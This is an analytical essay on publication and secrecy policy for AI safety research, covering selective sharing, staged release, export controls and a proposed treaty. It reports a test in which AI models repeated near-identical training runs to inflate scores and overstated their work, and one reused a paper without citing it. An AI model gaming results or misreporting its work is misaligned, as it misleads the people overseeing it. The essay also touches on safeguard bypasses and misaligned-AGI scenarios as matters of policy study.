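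Researchers often say that publishing a result is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable recommendation is that researchers disregard this counterfactual argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups hold the same dangerous result and each expects the others to publish it, all ten may publish, even if every one of them would have preferred that none did. The advice makes sense for groups that might agree on a common rule, but it is less convincing for a group whose rivals will publish regardless, since its silence only delays the result until one of them does.

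### How long others take to find a result

AI may shorten that delay if models can rediscover what a company withholds. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test of whether models could match a recent human discovery they had never read about. The discovery was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

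Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and effective the methods were.

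A company could therefore have kept this technique from a rival that could search for it only by giving one of these models a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time. But real rivals also have skilled researchers and much larger budgets, and the test covered only one discovery. The protection may not last long either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research.

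Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing the published technique without mentioning its source, but it still did not match the original result. Publishing a method can now pass it to AI models as well as to people, and a model may apply it for a user who has never heard of the paper.

A simple calculation shows what faster rediscovery would do to the decision. Suppose ten groups could find a withheld result, and each finds it at a rate of 0.05 a year. If they work independently, the average wait until the first one succeeds is

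1 / (10 × 0.05) = 2 years

If AI makes every group four times as fast, the average wait for rediscovery falls to six months. Secrecy then holds back both the harm and the good for a quarter as long. The choice between publishing and secrecy matters less, but the better option stays the same unless the trouble of keeping the secret outweighs the smaller benefit of secrecy.

### What secrecy costs

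The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* that secret technical projects get worse over time. Outside experts cannot point out flaws, and insiders who think their managers are wrong cannot ask those experts for support. Managers then settle technical disputes by politics, and secrecy hides the waste and favouritism that follow. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded because its scientists brought the habits of open research with them and the war ended before they lost those habits.

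Kantrowitz offered few examples. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have done secret work for decades without obviously deteriorating, and private companies routinely develop products in secret. The weaker claim, that secrecy consistently leaves more mistakes unfound because fewer people look for them, is easier to believe. Unfound mistakes matter a great deal in safety research, where a method can appear to work and fail only later, in a more capable system.

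Secrecy can protect some people while leaving others vulnerable, as an episode from cryptography shows. In the 1970s IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and IBM designed the cipher that became the American standard to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept the attack secret. The cipher's users were protected, and America's adversaries did not learn the attack from IBM, but designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it. When academics rediscovered the attack more than ten years later, they used it against several other ciphers, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had designed.

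An AI company that builds a safety method into its own models and keeps the method secret likewise protects only its own users. In a close race, a rival that has only a slower method may skip the precaution to keep its lead. An accident with the rival's system could harm everyone, including the company with the better method. Secrecy also wastes effort. If three companies each spend a year on the same problem, they may all follow the same dead end, because they rarely hear about one another's unpublished failures.

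### Safety work that companies withhold

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety research would become more important. In 2023 it gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's architecture, data and training method.

Google DeepMind has since tightened its rules too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said DeepMind had refused to publish research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing the paper might look like retaliation.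 A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses.

In 2025, people outside the AI companies complained that the companies were keeping safety work private for commercial reasons. One reply was that much of this work is on scalable oversight, which is also quite useful for capabilities, so a company would probably not want to publish it by default. That reply does not establish the motive, because a company that withholds such research also slows its rivals and can describe the decision as caution.

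A company's other actions are better evidence of why it keeps research private. A company that feared speeding up AI would hesitate to sell a more capable product based on the same research, and would look for ways to share the safety benefit with its competitors' safety teams. A company that feared competition would withhold the paper and sell the product. Anthropic fit the first pattern in 2022 when it held back the first version of Claude. The second pattern is now more common, since the leading companies often release strong models and say little about how they train them.

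The evidence that companies have tightened their publication rules is strongest for capabilities research. For safety research, the evidence is mostly accounts from employees, and the companies still publish important safety findings, including unflattering ones. In its 2026 account of developing Gemini 4 Argon, for example, Google disclosed the training mistake after which a model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

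Companies can also control what outsiders publish about their models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve METR's public account. METR disclosed this condition, so readers can allow for it, but they cannot know what a company asked an evaluator to remove.

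### Building AGI in secret

The stakes are higher if a company keeps a whole system secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. The company would fear public alarm, faster competition and government interference. Kokotajlo still expects it to tell the White House, because a president who was already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability.

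A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes to be aligned. If the system were aligned, the same few people could use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse it, for instance by asking it how to avoid a trial over risks they had taken.

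Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race more dangerous, for much the same reasons as Bostrom. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also thinks secrecy would keep the public ignorant without fooling the Chinese government. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

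Kokotajlo does not want companies to release the weights of such systems, because terrorists could use them. He proposes that once their systems exceed certain test scores, companies publish what their best internal models can do and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, which employees could criticise openly without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment.

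Companies could do all this without revealing how they train their models, so they could still keep some research private. The proposal would also help rivals check whether a company was racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that such checks make it easier to keep to a safe pace.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that publicity would do much about concentrated power. The reader argued that whoever chooses the system's goals will hold that power, and that if the developers tried to let the public choose, the government would probably take control of the process. The objection has some force, because ten thousand researchers with monitored access could find a flaw in the system but could not change whom it obeys.

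## Sharing with chosen parties and controlling research by law

The monitored access that Kokotajlo proposes is one option between full publication and silence. Developers can also show a result only to chosen people, release it in stages, or publish it under a licence that forbids some uses. Governments can limit exports or the research itself.

| Measure | Who decides | What outsiders receive | Who can enforce the limits |
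|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sharing | The developer | The result, if they are among the chosen | The developer, by contract or by ending the exchange |
| Trusted intermediary | Reviewers whom the developers accept | The part that the reviewers consider safe | The intermediary and the developer |
| Staged release | The developer | Weaker versions first | Nobody, once a version is out |
| Structured access | The developer | Use of a system, without its inner workings | The developer, by closing accounts |
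| Restrictive licence | The developer | Everything, with some uses forbidden | Courts, if the developer sues |
| Export control | A government | Whatever it exempts or licenses | That government, within its own reach |
| Treaty | Member states | Whatever research remains legal | Member states and inspectors |

### Selective sharing

Guest and colleagues recommend that people with a dual-use finding consider sharing it only with those working directly on safeguards for powerful AI. They add that this will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes the finding harder to check and build on.

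The invented method for tracing a model's mistakes to its training data shows when a small circle might help. In the worse version of that example, publication is worth 120 units to safety researchers but does a net harm of 80. Suppose the inventor instead tells only half of the 40 safety researchers. That is worth 60 if they keep the secret. If it leaks, everyone has the method and the net loss is 80 again. With ℓ as the chance of a leak,

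expected value = 60 × (1 − ℓ) − 80 × ℓ

Telling the 20 is better than telling nobody if ℓ, the chance of a leak, is below about 43 per cent. If each of them independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, ℓ is 18 per cent. If each has a 97 per cent chance, ℓ is 46 per cent, and the inventor should stay silent.

Most of the 20 would work for companies that also build more capable models, so the method is more likely to spread to their colleagues than to leak. If 120 of those colleagues adopt it and save five weeks each, the harm is 60 units, which is enough to cancel the benefit.

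Biologists once tried to set up selective sharing in a hurry. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of two papers on how bird flu could spread between ferrets. Officials meant to give the details to researchers with a legitimate need, but nobody found a workable way to do this. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, and the journals published both papers with their methods.

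### What companies and governments had exchanged by 2026

AI companies had more time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They spent about a year working out what they could share, and all six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum made the agreement public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers information about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

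The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for biology and hacking requests that could have good or bad purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no example.

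Most of this is easier to share than the findings Guest and colleagues had in mind. A jailbreak shows a rival where safeguards fail, and fixing that weakness gives the rival little commercial advantage. Neither account mentions members sharing alignment methods, such as training techniques or interpretability tools, though the "safety protocols" might include some.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. One is to inform "safety-specific model development practices", which can include generating training data to close a known safety gap. That limit is hard to enforce because a company trains safety and usefulness into the same model. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion of unpublished safety research, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders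 cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces the limit.

According to the comment, private channels between companies are still promising. Lawyers and press officers may let a company tell rival safety teams things they would not let it tell the public. Delaney and colleagues mention that companies also leave research unpublished because writing a paper is a lot of work. Companies could share rough notes through a private channel instead.

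The law may be an obstacle to sharing. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share with one another (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted agencies to clarify when they might have to disclose information that companies gave them voluntarily.

Rivals cooperate most readily when safety also serves their commercial interests. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary on business risk, cites Bloomberg as reporting that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The copying is done by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this transfers the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. The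 original developer also loses customers.

Governments have mostly received access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before release, and the British institute has similar arrangements. In 2025 the US center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its models. The institutes found ways around them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

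These exchanges are between one company and a government, so they do not by themselves pass a safety method to a rival. They may also conflict with oversight. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report, so it wants voluntary exchange kept separate from compulsory reporting. Separating them would encourage companies to be open, but regulators might then be slow to learn what the companies already know.

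In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. In September 2026, an OpenAI executive said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). If companies begin to exchange methods as well as flaws and test results, they may well do so through this partnership.

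### A trusted intermediary

Some people have suggested that a trusted intermediary could read a company's unpublished research, decide which details matter for safety, and pass on only those. How well this would work depends on the kind of result.

Google published a warning about its training mistake with Gemini 4 Argon without releasing the rest of its training recipe. Other developers need to know that a penalty on written reasoning made the model hide its shortcuts, and roughly how often, but they do not need the recipe. The safety benefits of OpenAI's work on step-by-step checking are harder to separate from its other uses, because the 800,000 labels used to train a model to spot bad reasoning also help developers build a model that is better at mathematics. An intermediary would therefore be most useful for sharing warnings, measurements and tests, and least useful for sharing training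 methods, where the worry about dual use is greatest.

The intermediary's reviewers would need to understand how companies train their best models, and most people with that knowledge work for those companies or could soon be hired by them. The intermediary would also hold several companies' secrets, which would make it a target for thieves.

The Forum comes closest to this role so far. It plans to develop and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to release publicly, but it has not said that it will separate the safety content of members' research from the rest. A looser proposal is a network of researchers at different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Their employers would not have made this promise, and researchers who changed jobs might find it hard to keep.

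### Release in stages

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that developers face difficult decisions about how widely to share findings, methods and models. The best-known attempt to share a model gradually is OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

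OpenAI used the interval to learn about misuse. It gave the larger models to a few outside research groups under a legal agreement, and one of them showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

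Other people could have ended the delay at any time. Connor Leahy, then a student and later the head of Conjecture, announced in June that he had built a model of the same size and would release it, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The two students at Brown released theirs in August, so anyone determined to have such a model waited about six months.

Nobody can tell whether delaying the full GPT-2 model for months prevented any harm, since the model did little damage when it came out. Delayed release would suit safety research better than it suited GPT-2 if chosen safety teams received results early and used the time. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers would do more for safety if outside safety researchers could read the relevant papers during that time.

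### Access instead of methods

A developer can also let people use a system without giving them the means to rebuild it. Toby Shevlane, who wrote about the offence-defence balance with Dafoe, named this approach "structured access" in 2022. OpenAI had already used it for GPT-3 in 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back, so the company could watch for misuse and close accounts. Neither is possible once people have a model's weights.

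The same arrangement can spread the benefit of a safety method. Since 2022 OpenAI has offered software developers a free service that labels harmful text, so a small company can screen its chatbot without learning how to train a classifier. OpenAI has also sold reinforcement learning as a service. Customers supply tasks and a way to grade the answers, and OpenAI trains the model without handing over the weights or its training code.

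Structured access fails in two main ways. Customers can use a system's answers to train their own systems, as the dispute over distillation shows. Researchers cannot examine a model's internals or check a safety method they can only use from outside. A developer can grant deeper access, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can then attach conditions to what the researchers publish.

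For methods that are dual-use in the second sense, the developer's ability to see what customers do matters most. In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges whether a piece of text breaks a written policy it is given. Small companies can now run such a filter privately and cheaply. A censor can also run it with a policy against criticism of the government, and OpenAI cannot see or stop this use.

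### Licences that restrict use

A licence lets a developer publish everything while forbidding certain uses. An international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids, among other things, spreading harmful falsehoods and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission.

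In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. Licences mainly restrain those whom the developer can identify and sue, such as large companies in countries with dependable courts. They do little to restrain a hostile government, which is the bad principal that matters most for censorship.

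Legal controls are even weaker for methods. Copyright protects the text of a paper or program but not the idea in it, so a reader can write new code for the same technique. A patent does cover the technique, but only in countries that grant one, and applying for it normally means publishing the details. A safety-minded group could in principle patent a method and license it only for safety work, but to enforce the patent it would have to prove that a rival was using the method in a secret training process. Google patented the transformer, but the whole industry uses it.

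### China's draft export controls

States can impose restrictions on people who never agreed to them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued the notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), and took comments until 15 November. The AI entries in the notice concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

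The outright bans would cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and agents designed for settings such as defence, as Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports. The draft also bans the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code. A longer list of technologies would need a licence. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

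- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

None of the entries described in the notice or these reports is specifically about alignment, but an unpublished alignment technique could fall under the controls if officials treat it as part of a restricted model's core technology. They could plausibly do so, because alignment training is a large part of what makes a finished model useful. A company would have to check its technique against the notice's annex, which sets the exact scope.

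The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. 荣 expects this exemption to cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, but not Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. New open-source releases of listed technology, work on international standards, and joint research that uses foreign resources would receive automatic licences, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services.

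These exemptions make sense if the aim is to keep China's open models popular, but they could leave the heaviest restrictions on the selective sharing that Guest and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive safety findings. A Chinese company could easily publish an alignment method. To license the same method, unpublished, to one trusted foreign laboratory, it might need a full export licence, unless the work counted as joint research.

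Until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign ownership. The notice does not specifically mention engineers who take what they know to a job abroad, although the ministry can add further cases. China had already taken a stronger step in April 2026, when it ordered Meta and Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, to undo Meta's purchase of Manus.

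The United States has tried similar controls. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply. In June 2026 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reported that the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. The bulletin's issue two weeks later reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, probably the order that had barred foreigners.

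### A treaty to stop some research

Export controls keep knowledge inside a country but do not slow research there. MIRI, which once tried to keep only its own results private, now wants governments to stop some research everywhere. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training and the research that could make those limits ineffective.

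The draft bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². The ban would begin at roughly three times the computation used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10²³ operations. China's draft export threshold is a hundred times higher. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to prevent secret training. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

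Limits on computing power become weaker as researchers find ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on more efficient training algorithms, or that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on spreading training over many ordinary computers. An international body would classify the research, and member states would turn the bans into national law. Research is harder to detect than chips, which inspectors can count, so this part of the agreement would depend much more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

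No government has adopted an agreement like this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have spoken in favour of slowing down, which makes some agreement easier to imagine than it was in 2025, but none of the four has endorsed a ban on this scale.

### Objections to legal control

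Defining forbidden research is the hardest part. A computing limit would not catch most alignment methods. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, half the amount at which monitoring would begin. Officials would therefore have to judge such work by what it might lead to. They would probably have objected to RLHF and approved the research on induction heads. A broad definition would stop useful safety research, while a narrow one would let researchers continue under another name. Registration or licensing by officials with technical expertise could reduce these errors, but every case would take time.

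Governments have also used control over research to suppress harmless or valuable work. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code, and in 1999 a panel of federal judges held that the code was protected speech. The government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could rehear the case. By then people had exported the encryption program PGP as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and scanned it back into a computer. Strong encryption now protects ordinary banking and private messages. Supporters of an AI treaty can argue that AI is much more dangerous than encryption, but officials also believed that encryption was exceptionally dangerous.

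Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The Forum's members are six of the largest developers. It plans to invite other frontier developers, but xAI and the Chinese companies are outside it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a body to set safety standards without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. If regulators or customers insisted on those standards, the three companies would have written the rules for their competitors. This objection is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which would cost the leading companies most. They could keep selling their existing models, but much of their value depends on building better ones.

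Guest and colleagues suggest that governments keep powerful AI from malicious principals by denying them access to large computing clusters and limiting open release of the most powerful models. Both measures would leave safety papers in circulation, but neither would stop a malicious government that has its own chips.

Restricting access to research also withholds safety methods from people who may need them. DeepSeek learned constitutional AI from a public paper and would not have received it through the Forum. China's draft restricts AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities, which could slow foreign attackers but would also deny foreign defenders a way to find flaws first.

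Governments that refuse to share technology may still be able to agree on a narrower exchange. According to Chan, China and the United States were making progress in 2026 on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. One government could use it to warn the other that a safeguard had failed, without explaining how to build the system that the safeguard was meant to protect.
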